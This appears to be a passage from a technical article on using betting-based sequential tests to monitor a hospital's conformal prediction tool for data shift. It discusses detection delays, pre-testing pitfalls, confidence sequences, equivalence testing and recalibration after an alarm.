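An operator who does not know which kind of change to expect can put half of the capital on each bet and add up their wealth. The better bet then has to multiply its stake by at most 200 instead of 100, which raises the log-wealth it needs by at most ln 2 = 0.69. In the experiments with shifts of the mean, this portfolio was at most three outcomes slower than the bet on the average alone. Both bets can still miss other kinds of change.

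### Finding the delay by simulation

The delay formula assumes an ideal bet and a sudden shift. A real system has daily batches, bettors that restart, and perhaps an adaptive threshold that removes evidence of the shift, so the hospital should simulate the test it will run.

1. Choose the smallest shift that would matter to patients, such as a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15%. Clinicians should make this choice, before anyone sees the monitoring data.
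2. Choose several quiet periods before the shift, for example none, 30 days and a year.
3. Generate several thousand streams without a shift and check the false-alarm rate. Draw a new calibration set for each stream, so that the result includes the luck of the draw.
4. Add the shift and run the test again, with the same batches, bets and updates as in live use. For a score test, alter recorded scores in several ways, including a wider spread with the same average.
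5. Record the median delay, the delay that nine runs in ten stay within, the extra misses by the time of the alarm, and the share of runs that are still silent at the end.

If the delay is too long, the hospital can tailor the bets to the chosen shift, accept a larger δ, or collect more calibration cases, which would also let it use a smaller allowance.

Simulation can also lower the alarm level. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* uses the same ranking argument as conformal prediction. The operator might simulate 9,999 shift-free streams of the planned length and record the highest wealth in each. With δ = 0.01, the alarm level is the 9,900th smallest of these maxima. If nothing has shifted, the live stream is exchangeable with the simulated ones, so its highest wealth exceeds that level with probability at most 1%.

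The gain is modest because the delay depends on the logarithm of the alarm level. Cutting the level from 100 to 50 shortens the delay by about 15%. The bound also covers only the planned period, so this approach suits a trial of fixed length. For a miss test with fixed bets, the simulated streams should have a miss rate equal to the allowance, the worst case the bound must cover.

The hospital should then report the delay next to δ. For example, a miss test with an allowance of 12%, a bet aimed at 15% and one new bettor each morning, funded by Farran's shares, has about a 3% risk of ever raising a false alarm, including the risk from an unlucky calibration draw. By a rough calculation, if the miss rate rises from 10% to 15% after 30 quiet days, the alarm typically comes about 25 days later, after about 125 extra misses, and nine times in ten it comes within about six weeks. If the miss rate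 rises only to 12%, the alarm will probably never sound.

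## Coverage given a passed test when the data may have shifted

Every test takes time to detect a shift, so some patients receive trusted predictions after the data have changed. The hospital cannot tell which patients these are. It can estimate the miss rate among all trusted predictions, but only by assuming how often shifts occur and how well the test detects them.

### What silence can change

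Suppose the threshold is fixed and patients' outcomes are independent of one another. Someone who knew the calibration set, and knew whether the data had shifted, would then learn nothing about the next patient from the test's silence. (An infection that spreads between patients would break the independence, because recent outcomes would then help to predict the next one.)

The hospital doesn't know whether the data have shifted, so silence is still informative. Imagine many hospitals that run the same tool and test. Let s be the probability that the data have shifted, given silence. Let q be the average miss rate at silent hospitals with a shift, and a the average at silent hospitals without one. Then

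P(miss given silent) = s × q + (1 − s) × a.

The no-shift bounds showed that a lies between about 9.1% and 10.1% when δ = 0.01. The test's silence lowers s if a shift makes an alarm more likely. Silence can affect q only by changing which calibration sets, and therefore which thresholds, remain among the silent hospitals.

If scores have shifted upwards, the effect on q is favourable. A bettor with ε = 1 who ranks new patients against the original 999 scores gains on high p-values. The p-value depends on how many reference scores are below a new patient's score, so raising one of the 999 can only lower the p-value and the bettor's wealth, which makes silence more likely. The same change can only raise the threshold, which means fewer misses. Since the calibration scores are independent, Harris's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that silence and high thresholds tend to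 occur together. The silent hospitals therefore miss no more often, on average, than all hospitals with the same shift. A miss test with a fixed positive bet has the same property. A two-sided test should behave similarly, because after an upward shift nearly all its alarms come from the upward bets.

The benefit is limited. Suppose scores are normally distributed and a shift doubles the miss rate to 20%. By a rough calculation, the miss rate after the shift has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across calibration sets. If the test were still silent at half of these hospitals, and those were exactly the half with the highest thresholds, their average miss rate would be about 18.8%. The main benefit of silence therefore has to come from a lower s.

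### Updating the chance of a shift

Take 1,000 hospitals and suppose that the data shift at launch in 200 of them, a prior chance of 20%. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so it stays silent at 760 of the 800 hospitals without a shift. If its power is 0.3, it also stays silent at 140 of the 200 with one. The chance of a shift given silence is then

140/(140 + 760) = 15.6%.

With a power of 0.9, only 20 shifted hospitals are silent, and the chance falls to 20/780, or 2.6%.

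Suppose the shift raises the miss rate from 10% to 25%, and ignore the small changes in the mix of thresholds. Without a test, the average miss rate would be 13%. Among hospitals where the weaker test is silent, it is

0.156 × 0.25 + 0.844 × 0.10 = 0.123,

so passing the test has removed less than a quarter of the excess. Among hospitals where the stronger test is silent, the rate is 10.4%.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

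odds of a shift given silence = prior odds × (1 − power)/(1 − δ).

If the power is no greater than δ, silence does not lower the odds of a shift. This happens when the scores spread out while the average p-value stays at 0.5 and the test bets only on that average. The odds after silence also depend on the prior probability of a shift. At hospitals where half of all deployments shift, the chance of a shift is still 42% after the weaker test stays silent, and the average miss rate is 16.4%.

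Silence is much better evidence against large shifts than against small ones. Suppose that at launch the miss rate rises to 12% in 100 of the 1,000 hospitals and to 20% in another 100, and each hospital runs a miss test with b = 0.10 and δ = 0.01. After ten days, the test is still silent in about 83 of the hospitals with the small rise, practically none of those with the large rise, and at least 792 of the other 800. A hospital whose test is still silent has about a 9.5% chance of having shifted, down from 20%, and almost all of that chance comes from the small shift. The average miss rate is about 10.2% in the hospitals with silent tests, compared with 11.2% in all 1,000.

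These calculations need a prior and a specified shift, which the monitoring data don't provide. *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity* (2022) similarly concludes that passing or failing a test of a statistical model is not, in general, evidence about whether an estimate is valid unless one adds untestable assumptions. A hospital that reports "the alarm is silent, so the chance of a shift is 3%" should also report the prior and the shift it assumed.

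### When shifts keep arriving

A tool in long use faces repeated shifts. Suppose a shift arrives after 10,000 outcomes on average, which is 100 days at the hospital's pace, and raises the miss rate to 12%. A miss test with b = 0.10 takes about 2,190 outcomes to detect it. The hospital then recalibrates successfully and starts again. Each cycle contains on average 10,000 trusted cases before the shift and 2,190 after it, so the post-shift share is

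2,190/(10,000 + 2,190) = 18%.

The miss rate among all trusted cases is 0.18 × 12% + 0.82 × 10%, or about 10.4%. The table repeats the calculation for other shifts and for the allowance of 0.123 that protects hospitals with an unlucky calibration set. The calculation ignores false alarms and any second shift before the alarm.

| Miss rate after the shift | Post-shift share, b = 0.10 | Miss rate of trusted cases | Post-shift share, b = 0.123 | Miss rate of trusted cases |
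|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 46% | 10.5% | Approaches 100% | Approaches 11% |
| 12% | 18% | 10.4% | Approaches 100% | Approaches 12% |
| 13% | 9% | 10.3% | 67% | 12.0% |
| 15% | 4% | 10.2% | 13% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 1% | 10.1% | 2% | 10.2% |

With the wider allowance, the worst shift in the table is a rise to 13%. This is just outside the range the test allows, so the test eventually detects it, but by then most trusted cases have come after the shift.

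The 18% figure is optimistic because it uses the detection delay for a shift on the first day of monitoring. If the shift comes after 100 quiet days, a test that starts a new bettor each morning, with the slower-shrinking shares of capital, would need about 6,000 outcomes to detect it, by a rough calculation. The post-shift share would then exceed a third.

A longer silence also does not make the current patient safer. Two silent years are strong evidence that no large shift happened in the first year, but a shift may have begun last week. If the alarm were equally likely to come at each outcome after a shift, the chance that the data had already shifted would settle at about 2,190/10,000, or 22%, however long the silence lasted. This is higher than 18% because it counts only long silent runs and leaves out the cases soon after each restart.

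### What happened when researchers tested first

Statisticians and economists have for decades studied a similar procedure called pre-testing, in which an analyst checks an assumption and treats it as true if the check passes. The best-documented case is the comparison of trends before a policy takes effect. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille proved that confidence intervals remain valid after a passed check if the trends really are parallel, but the check is meant to detect cases where they are not.

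Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, searched three leading economics journals and found 70 papers with a plot of such trends. Twelve had the data and the kind of estimate the analysis needed. For each, Roth kept the original study's number of periods and statistical noise, then added a steady difference in trends that the usual check would detect half the time. In the worst case, the resulting bias was larger than the study's reported effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the twelve papers discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out.

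A symmetry explains why the check is so weak. Suppose there is one period before the policy and one after it, each compared with the same reference period, and the policy has no effect. A steady trend moves the two comparisons equally far from zero in opposite directions. If they are equally noisy and the check misses the trend half the time, the estimate also shows a false effect half the time, ten times the intended 5%. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) adds that if the two comparisons are statistically independent, the false-effect rate is still one half among studies that pass the check. Similarly, once the threshold and the shift are fixed, the hospital's next patient has the same risk whether or not the test detects the shift.

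In Roth's simulations, the comparisons were not independent, and estimates that passed the check were usually more biased. For a trend that the check detected half the time, keeping only the passing results increased the bias in the average effect by up to 48% and the bias in the first-period effect by up to 103%. In ten of the twelve studies, the added bias in the average effect had the same sign as the bias from the trend.

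The cause is the shared reference period. On a rising trend, the earlier period lies below the reference and the later one above it. If chance pushes the reference down, the earlier gap shrinks and the check is more likely to pass, while the later gap grows. At the hospital, the calibration set is the shared reference, but after an upward shift the monitored patients and the next patient both lie above it. If chance pushes the calibration scores up, the test is less likely to detect the shift, but the threshold is also higher, so there are fewer misses. The hospital would have the economists' problem if scores first fell and then rose. Calibration sets with low scores would be more likely to pass a two-sided test during the fall, and their low thresholds would cause more misses after the rise.

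Roth also considers a journal that publishes only studies that pass, and splits the result in the same way as the formula for the hospital. The average bias in published work changes by a factor equal to

(share of biased studies after the check / share before) × (bias of those that pass / bias without the check).

The first ratio is usually below 1, but the second can exceed 1. The first ratio is 15.6/20 = 0.78 for the hospital's weaker test and 0.13 for the stronger one. After an upward shift the second ratio is at most 1, so the gate reduces the average excess of misses, but only slightly when the test has low power.

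Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated studies in which the policy had no effect but the groups' trends differed by 0.10 standard deviations per period. Without a check for parallel trends, 71.7% of the studies found a false effect. Among studies that passed the check, the rate was lower, at 24.9%, but still nearly five times the nominal 5%. The check worked properly when the trends were parallel, rejecting in only about 3% to 4% of runs.

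Passing a check does not always make inference worse. De Chaisemartin and d'Haultfoeuille (2026), in *Is Inference Conditional on Not Rejecting a Pre-Test Less Reliable*, give conditions under which confidence intervals have higher coverage after a pass even though the tested assumption is false. But Hennig (2020), in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, writes that when an assumption fails in a way that matters, passing often brings no improvement and sometimes makes the method perform worse. Whether a pass raises or lowers coverage depends on how the check and the estimate share data, so the hospital has to work this out for its own test and cannot rely on the answer from economics.

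### A check that chooses between two methods

Researchers use some pre-tests to choose a method rather than to decide whether to report a result. Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione (2018), in *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the coverage probability*, studied a common example with repeated measurements of the same people. A random-intercept model gives shorter confidence intervals than a fixed-effects model but, unlike that model, requires people's unmeasured traits to be uncorrelated with the variable of interest. Researchers use the Hausman test to check for this correlation, and they use the shorter interval if they do not find it.

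With 100 people measured three times and a Hausman test at the 5% level, the coverage of the nominal 95% interval fell to about 75% in the worst case. The worst case occurs when the correlation is large enough to bias the estimate but too small for the test to detect reliably. Collecting more data moves the worst case to a smaller correlation but doesn't remove it. In *The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data* (2014), an earlier version of the work, the coverage curve kept its shape for samples of 25 to 1,000 people once the correlation was rescaled for sample size.

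Raising the level of the Hausman test to 50% brought the minimum coverage much closer to 95%. At that level, the test rejects half the time even when the assumption holds, so researchers use the safer model more often.

Even so, Kabaila and colleagues found that researchers would do better to skip the test. They shortened the fixed-effects interval until its coverage matched the minimum coverage of the two-step procedure. On average, the two-step interval was then 2.0 to 4.9 times as long with a 5% test, and 1.2 to 1.8 times as long with a 50% test.

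The hospital has no equally safe alternative, because no useful prediction set keeps its coverage for the next patient under every possible shift. The nearest substitute is the moving threshold, updated only on trusted cases. With a step size of 0.05, the number of misses among T trusted patients then stays within 21 of 0.10 × T, even after a shift, because the sum that bounds the misses runs over those patients alone. Humbert and colleagues tested a similar adaptive method on electricity prices, issuing an interval only when the previous price was below a limit, and the share of misses among the issued intervals stayed close to the target. But updating the threshold this way controls the long-run average of misses, not the next patient's risk, and it removes evidence that the shift test needs.

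### Which corrections carry over

A more sensitive test would help here too, because it lowers s. If the hospital also used the 50% level, the alarm would sound at a wealth of 2 instead of 100. The delay in detecting a rise to 12% would drop from 2,190 outcomes to about 330, and the post-shift share of trusted cases would fall from 18% to about 3%. However, a monitoring run would have a chance of up to one half of ending in a false alarm. The general bound on the miss rate without a shift would also loosen from 10.1% to 20%, although the exact 10% for a growing reference would still hold. In Kabaila and colleagues' setting, a false alarm only makes the interval longer. A hospital that has to withdraw its tool after every alarm could not accept such a high false alarm rate, but one that only switches to larger prediction sets might accept a rate between 1% and 50%.

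Conditional intervals correct for selection by using the estimate's distribution among datasets that would have passed the test, rather than its ordinary distribution. Bi, Kang and Taylor (2020), in *Inferring Treatment Effects After Testing Instrument Strength in Linear Models*, did this for a study that used distance from a college to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings. The method requires distance to be closely related to schooling, which the original analysis had checked first. Accounting for that check changed the p-value for the effect from 0.016 to 0.602. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, derive similar intervals for results that researchers decide to report after seeing their data, and note that no correction is needed when that decision is independent of the estimate.

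The conformal versions, by Zheng and Jin and by Sale and Ramdas, keep the new patient exchangeable with a suitably chosen comparison group. A shift breaks that exchangeability, so these methods can correct for selection when nothing has changed but cannot restore coverage lost to a shift. Conditional intervals in economics have the same limit. If the trends differ, an interval that corrects only for the passed check covers the policy's effect plus the bias, not the effect alone.

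Another proposal is to make the estimate independent of the check, most simply by splitting the data. Bi and colleagues reject splitting for their own problem because it wastes statistical power. The hospital could set its threshold with 500 calibration cases and use the other 499 as the test's reference. For any given shift, the distribution of thresholds would then be the same whether or not the test stayed silent. But the standard deviation of the true miss rate would rise from 0.95 to 1.34 percentage points, and the power ceiling for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at launch would fall from 0.80 to 0.46. Splitting makes little sense here, because the hospital would also lose a benefit of using the same data for both: after an upward shift, high thresholds are more likely when the test is silent, and they help.

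Sarfati and Vilfort avoid splitting by subtracting from the estimate the part that the check predicts. This removes the selection effect but can increase the bias from a failed assumption. In the example with one period on each side of the policy, let the trend add g per period, so that the earlier comparison averages −g and the later one g. In the standard case where the noise is equal in all periods, the two have a correlation of one half. The corrected estimate is the later comparison minus half the earlier one, which averages

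g + g/2 = 1.5g.

With the correction, the bias is 1.5 times as large as without it, and the confidence interval is narrower. This is consistent with Sarfati and Vilfort's proof that their correction minimises the worst-case bias among linear adjustments, because the proof covers departures in every direction and a steady trend is only one of them. They also do not address the power of the check. The correction has no direct conformal version, because it relies on the estimate and the check being jointly normal in large samples, while a prediction set concerns a single new outcome.

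None of these corrections limits how bad an undetected shift can be. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, set a limit by assuming that if the difference in trends before the policy is below a level fixed in advance, the later difference is no worse than the earlier one. The researcher estimates the earlier difference and widens the confidence interval to allow for its size and uncertainty. Given a passed test, the interval has valid coverage in large samples, even if the trends are not exactly parallel.

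They applied this to a reform in Vietnam that abolished elected district councils in some areas. For cultural programmes and tap water, the earlier differences were acceptable and the new intervals were wider than the usual ones. For agricultural centres, the difference was too large, so they reported no interval.

The hospital could in principle use this approach too, because it also has settled outcomes from which to estimate how much the miss rate may have risen. It would have to assume that the next patients are no more likely to be missed than those whose outcomes are already settled. That assumption fails if a shift begins after the latest settled outcome.

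## Replacing the passed test with a stated bound on misses

The hospital can derive a coverage figure from a silent shift test only by making assumptions about how often shifts occur and how large they are. With fewer assumptions, it can make a weaker claim by bounding the misses that have already happened or the coverage lost to a measured change in the scores. It can also wait to trust the tool until the evidence supports it.

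### What silence implies about past misses

A silent miss test puts a ceiling on the number of misses so far. If the bettor aims at a miss rate q and the allowance is b, the wealth after t outcomes with K misses is

(q/b)^K × ((1 − q)/(1 − b))^(t − K).

While the alarm is silent, this number is below 1/δ, which limits K. With b = 0.10, δ = 0.01 and a bet aimed at a 20% miss rate, if the alarm is still silent after 2,000 outcomes, there have been at most 296 misses, or 14.8%.

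The ceiling is lower if the hospital spreads its capital evenly over every target q between b and 1. In *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies*, Ryu and Bhatt (2022) treat each bettor as splitting a stake between two horses, here "miss" and "covered". They show that any mixture of such bettors is also a legitimate strategy, so the false-alarm bound still holds. The ceiling follows in three steps.

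1. Let r = K/t be the observed miss rate. In hindsight the best target was r, and a bettor who put everything on it would have a wealth of exp(t × KL(r, b)).
2. Targets close to r do almost as well. Laplace's method, which replaces the peak of an integral with a bell curve, gives the mixture's wealth as roughly the best bettor's wealth times √(2πr(1 − r)/t)/(1 − b). For the hospital after 2,000 outcomes, that factor is about 2%.
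3. Silence means that the mixture's wealth is below 1/δ. Taking logarithms gives

t × KL(r, b) < ln(1/δ) + ½ ln(t/(2πr(1 − r))) + ln(1 − b).

The last term is negative because the mixture assigns no capital to targets below b. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) uses the same approximation to explain the size of its confidence sets.

For t = 2,000, the right-hand side is 4.61 + 3.98 − 0.11 = 8.48. The left-hand side is 8.36 with 257 misses and 8.64 with 258. So if the test is silent, there have been at most 257 misses, an observed miss rate of at most 12.9%.

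This argument doesn't use probability, so the ceiling holds for any sequence of outcomes, including dependent and drifting ones. But it limits only the average miss rate over the silent stretch. If the tool missed 190 of the first 1,900 patients, it could miss 67 of the next 100 without setting off the alarm, and the next patient's risk could be higher still.

Restarting the bets tightens the limit on recent misses. Suppose a new mixture starts each morning with Farran's shares of the capital. If the test is still silent after 20 days, there were at most 27 misses on the last day, which is still almost three times the intended rate.

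The hospital has to count its misses to run the test, so it learns nothing new from these ceilings. If the count is 200, the observed miss rate is 10%, and "at most 257" describes the same data less precisely. The ceiling is useful mainly to a regulator or a buyer who sees only whether the alarm has sounded.

### Confidence sequences for the miss rate

The observed miss rate also reflects chance, so the hospital should report a range for the underlying rate. An ordinary 99% confidence interval is valid for a single look at the data. A 99% confidence sequence gives a new interval after each outcome, and the probability that every interval contains the underlying rate is at least 99%, so staff can look every day and stop whenever they like.

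One way to build a confidence sequence is to run a separate betting test against every candidate miss rate m and discard a candidate when its test's wealth reaches 1/δ. The remaining candidates form the interval. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* cites a result that inverting tests in this way can match or improve on any other construction.

The table compares the two kinds of statement for b = 0.10 and δ = 0.01. The intervals come from an even mixture over all targets between 0 and 1.

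| Outcomes so far | Most misses a silent test allows | 99% confidence sequence if exactly 10% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 (22.0%) | 2.3% to 24.9% |
| 1,000 | 140 (14.0%) | 6.6% to 14.3% |
| 2,000 | 257 (12.9%) | 7.4% to 13.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,132 (11.3%) | 8.7% to 11.4% |

After 2,000 outcomes, an ordinary interval would run from 8.3% to 11.7%. The extra width pays for the right to look at any time.

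These intervals assume that each case has the same probability of a miss, given the past. Suppose instead that the miss rate is 5% for the first thousand patients and 15% for the next thousand. A bettor who adapts can then profit in both halves by betting against a candidate rate of 10%, even though 10% is the average. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use a different construction when the rate may drift.

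That construction comes from *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). It gives an interval for the running miss rate, which is the average so far of each case's probability of a miss given the cases before it. The cases don't have to be independent or identically distributed. By a rough calculation, 200 misses in 2,000 outcomes give an interval from about 6.5% to 13.5%, so dropping the constant-rate assumption lowers the bottom of the interval by about 0.9 percentage points and raises the top by about 0.5.

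Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give another formula for bounding a drifting average. In their experiments, its bound was usually narrower than the 2018 one, except at extremely large sample sizes. It does less well when misses are rare. At a constant miss rate of 10%, its long-run width is about 1.8 times that of a comparable bound computed with the variance known in advance.

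Cruder bounds can be much wider. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) certifies a deployed model's risk with Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, and divides the permitted error probability among all sample sizes. With Farran's shares, this method would put the hospital's upper limit at about 17% after 2,000 outcomes, although 10% of cases were misses. The proof also assumes independent, identically distributed outcomes.

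A running average responds slowly to a new shift, however good the interval around it is. To make any claim about tomorrow's patients, the hospital has to assume that their miss rate will be no worse than the average so far. It should state this assumption explicitly, because no confidence sequence supports it.

### How much coverage a change in scores can cost

The scores give a different kind of bound, equal to the original 90% coverage guarantee minus the largest loss of coverage that a shift could have caused. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound of this kind that needs no assumption about the data.

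Their bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let S be the list of the n calibration scores and the new score, and let Sⁱ be the same list with the new score and the i-th calibration score exchanged. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) × Σ d(S, Sⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance and the sum runs over the calibration cases.

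The proof starts with a score picked at random from the whole list. At least 90% of the scores in any list are at or below that list's 90% threshold, so the random pick is covered with probability at least 90%. Swapping the new score with a random member of the list puts such a pick in the new case's place. Each swap changes the coverage probability by at most d(S, Sⁱ). If the data are exchangeable, these distances are zero and the original guarantee holds.

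If the cases are independent and the distance between a calibration score and the new score is d, the term for that calibration score in the sum is at most 2d − d². Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the proof needs only the distance between scores, which can be small even when the patients' full records have changed greatly.

A simpler argument gives a better bound when the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution and the new score is independent of them. Let F(x) and G(x) be the probabilities that a calibration score and a new score are at most x. If the threshold is x, the new coverage is

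G(x) = F(x) − (F(x) − G(x)) ≥ F(x) − gap,

where the gap is the largest difference between F and G at any value. Averaged over calibration sets, F at the threshold is at least 1 − α, so coverage is at least 1 − α − gap. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses this argument with total variation as the gap. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove the version with the largest difference between F and G, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is never larger than total variation.

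Only an upward shift in scores lowers coverage, so the hospital can also ignore values at which G exceeds F. The table applies the bounds to the three changes introduced earlier, for a threshold with 90% coverage at calibration.

| Change | Coverage guaranteed by exchanging scores | By the largest gap | By the largest upward gap | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower recoveries | 71% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
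| New infection | 71% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Healthier intake | 39% | 69% | 84% | 90% |

The gap bound is exact for the new infection, which moves a tenth of all patients from a low score to one above the threshold. Slower recoveries move just as many patients, but their new scores stay below the threshold, so coverage does not fall. The bound is the same for both changes because it allows for the worst possible threshold.

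In practice the hospital has to estimate the gap from settled outcomes. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result, limits the error of an observed distribution function at all values at once. With 999 calibration scores, 2,000 new scores and 99% confidence, the two errors add up to 8.8 percentage points. If the observed upward gap is 2 points, the hospital can claim coverage of at least

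90% − 2% − 8.8% = 79.2%.

After only 100 new outcomes, the same observed gap would support a claim of 67%. The alarm is silent on both dates, so only the stated bound shows the difference in evidence. This calculation assumes one planned look at the data. *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) develops bounds on distances between distributions that hold at all times, for independent, identically distributed data.

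If the hospital keeps one threshold, it should count misses. With 200 misses in 2,000 outcomes, the confidence sequence for a constant miss rate supports a coverage claim of 87%, compared with 79% from the gap bound. The gap bound is useful when the hospital may want another threshold later, because one estimate covers every threshold. It also helps with planning. If staff assume that no future shift will exceed 4 points, they can keep coverage at 90% or more by setting the target miss rate at 6%, which means using the 940th smallest calibration score.

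The result then depends entirely on the assumed 4 points. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is meaningless when the bound is extremely large, and they recommend the method when users know something in advance about the likely drift. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical value of such corrections in conformal prediction debatable, because more calibration data does not reduce a real shift.

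*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) addresses shifts where only unlabelled data are available. It bounds a total coverage gap by averaging the difference between the two score distributions over the calibration scores. This average can be small even when coverage falls a lot at the one threshold the hospital uses. Like any method without new labels, it also cannot detect the new infection.

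### Withholding trust until the evidence arrives

All the gates so far start open, so a lack of data counts in the tool's favour. Equivalence testing reverses this. Researchers use it, for example, to show that two medicines have practically the same effect. They test the hypothesis that the difference is at least some margin, and may claim equivalence only after rejecting it. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) extends the method to betting and to continuous monitoring.

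For the hospital, the hypothesis becomes "the miss rate is at least 12%", and the bettor now gains from covered cases. If the bet is designed for a true miss rate of 10%, a miss multiplies the wealth by 0.10/0.12 = 0.83 and a covered case multiplies it by 0.90/0.88 = 1.023. The hospital starts trusting the calibration when the wealth reaches 100. If every case has at least a 12% chance of a miss, given the past, the bettor's wealth is never expected to grow, and the probability of ever granting trust is at most 1%. If the bettor never bets, trust is now never granted.

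At a true rate of 10%, the log-wealth grows by KL(0.10, 0.12) = 0.00199 per outcome. Reaching ln 100 = 4.61 takes about 2,300 outcomes, or 23 days. A hospital that can confirm only ten randomly chosen outcomes a day would wait 230 days.

With the best bet, the wait would be about 540 outcomes at a true rate of 8% and about 9,500 at 11%. The bet aimed at 10% loses capital on average once the true rate passes 10.97%, so with that bet about 15% of correctly calibrated hospitals would probably never be trusted. Spreading the capital over all targets below 12% avoids this problem but lengthens the wait at a true rate of 10% to about 3,400 outcomes.

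The table compares the two defaults at b = 0.12 and δ = 0.01. The delays assume that the true rate stays constant from launch and that the bet is aimed at that rate.

| | Trust until an alarm | Withhold trust until evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error with at most 1% probability | Raising an alarm although the miss rate never exceeds 12% | Granting trust although the miss rate is always at least 12% |
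| Settled outcomes needed before the first trusted prediction | None | About 2,300 at a true rate of 10% |
| True rate 10% | Trusted from the first patient | Trusted after about 23 days |
| True rate 11% | Trusted from the first patient | Trusted after about 95 days |
| True rate 13% | Trusted for about 100 days | Probably never trusted |
| True rate 20% | Trusted for about two days | Probably never trusted |

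Whether to trust or withhold trust by default depends on how much harm a withheld prediction does. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hospitals launch with a miss rate of 20% and the rest with 10%. Trusting by default leads to about 3,600 extra misses before the alarms sound. Withholding trust avoids nearly all of them, but the 800 good hospitals go without about 1.8 million trusted predictions, or about 500 for each extra miss avoided. If the bad hospitals have a miss rate of 13% instead, there are about 60,000 extra misses to avoid, and the good hospitals go without only about 30 trusted predictions for each. Withholding trust is therefore most attractive against small, lasting faults, which the ordinary alarm takes longest to find.

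The hospital could do part of the waiting before launch, either by running the tool without showing clinicians its predictions or by using the 3,000 settled cases from its trial. The trial cases count as evidence only if patients after launch resemble those in the trial, and a closed gate was supposed to avoid that kind of assumption.

A wealth of 100 is evidence only against the claim that the miss rate was at least 12% for every case. The rate may have been low in the first two weeks and high since. A hospital that allows for drift can instead wait until the upper limit for the running miss rate falls below 12%, which by a rough calculation takes about 5,200 outcomes at a true rate of 10%. Even then, a shift may begin the next day, so the hospital still needs either an ordinary miss test to withdraw trust or an expiry date after which it must re-establish trust from new outcomes.

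The 12% margin may be hard to defend. Koobs and Koning argue that analysts should stop testing against a fixed margin and report the smallest margin that the data support. Earlier critics called such a margin exploratory, because it is chosen so that the data reject it. Koobs and Koning reply that it is more useful for decisions. If harm grows with the miss rate, the harm from any decision is, with 99% confidence, no greater than the harm calculated at the reported margin. With 200 misses in 2,000 outcomes, and assuming a constant rate, the hospital would report "below 13.0%" and let each ward decide whether that is good enough. Koobs and Koning accept a fixed margin where the consequences change only at that point, for example if a regulator required withdrawal at 12%.

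## Recalibrating after an alarm

After an alarm, the hospital can no longer trust its calibration and needs a new one. The new calibration requires cases from after the shift, but the alarm does not show when the shift began.

### Old cases in the new calibration set

The alarm sounds after the shift, with a delay that nobody observes. Suppose the miss rate jumps from 10% to 20% and the alarm sounds 200 outcomes later. If the hospital immediately recalibrates on its latest 999 cases, 799 of them will be from before the shift.

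The new threshold leaves about 10% of this mixture above it. If f is the share of old cases, then

f × (miss rate among old cases) + (1 − f) × (miss rate among new cases) = 10%.

Old cases have lower scores, so fewer than 10% of them lie above the threshold, and more than 10% of the new cases must lie above it. The table gives the result for normally distributed scores.

| Share of old cases in the new calibration set | Miss rate of future patients |
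|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 13.7% |
| 80% | 17.1% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

In the example, recalibrating at once removes less than a third of the excess misses.

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate using only cases that arrive after the alarm. The hospital needs ten days to collect 999 of them, and the 99% upper bound on its miss rate is then 12.3%, as it was at launch. It could reopen the gate after two days with 199 cases, but the bound would be 15.5%. Many cases arrived after the shift but before the alarm, and the hospital could recalibrate sooner by including them if it knew which ones they were.

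### Confidence sets for the change point

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a set of candidate times for the shift, using only the data up to the alarm. They prove that no such set can contain T, the first case after the shift, with probability 95% for every possible T if the detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. This includes every detector with a finite average run length.

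The proof starts from the fact that the set contains only times up to the alarm, so it cannot contain T if the alarm comes first. Before case T arrives, the data behave as they would with no shift. The probability that the set contains T is therefore at most the probability that the detector would raise no alarm before T if there were no shift. If the detector always raises a false alarm eventually, this probability falls to zero as T grows.

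They therefore require 95% coverage only among runs in which the alarm comes at or after the shift. The impossibility result does not apply to the hospital's alarm, because its lifetime false-alarm probability is at most 1%. A 95% conditional guarantee then gives an unconditional guarantee of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%.

The 2025 method needs the possible distributions before and after the shift to be specified in advance, with no overlap between them. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove that requirement in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, assuming only that the cases on each side of the shift are exchangeable among themselves. Their method tests every candidate time t up to the alarm.

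1. Assume that the shift came at t.
2. Run a conformal test martingale forwards from t to the alarm, ranking each score only among those since t. If the shift really came later, this stretch mixes old and new cases, and the wealth tends to grow.
3. Run another backwards from t − 1 to the first case. If the shift really came earlier, this stretch is the mixed one.
4. Keep t unless one of the two wealth processes exceeds its limit.

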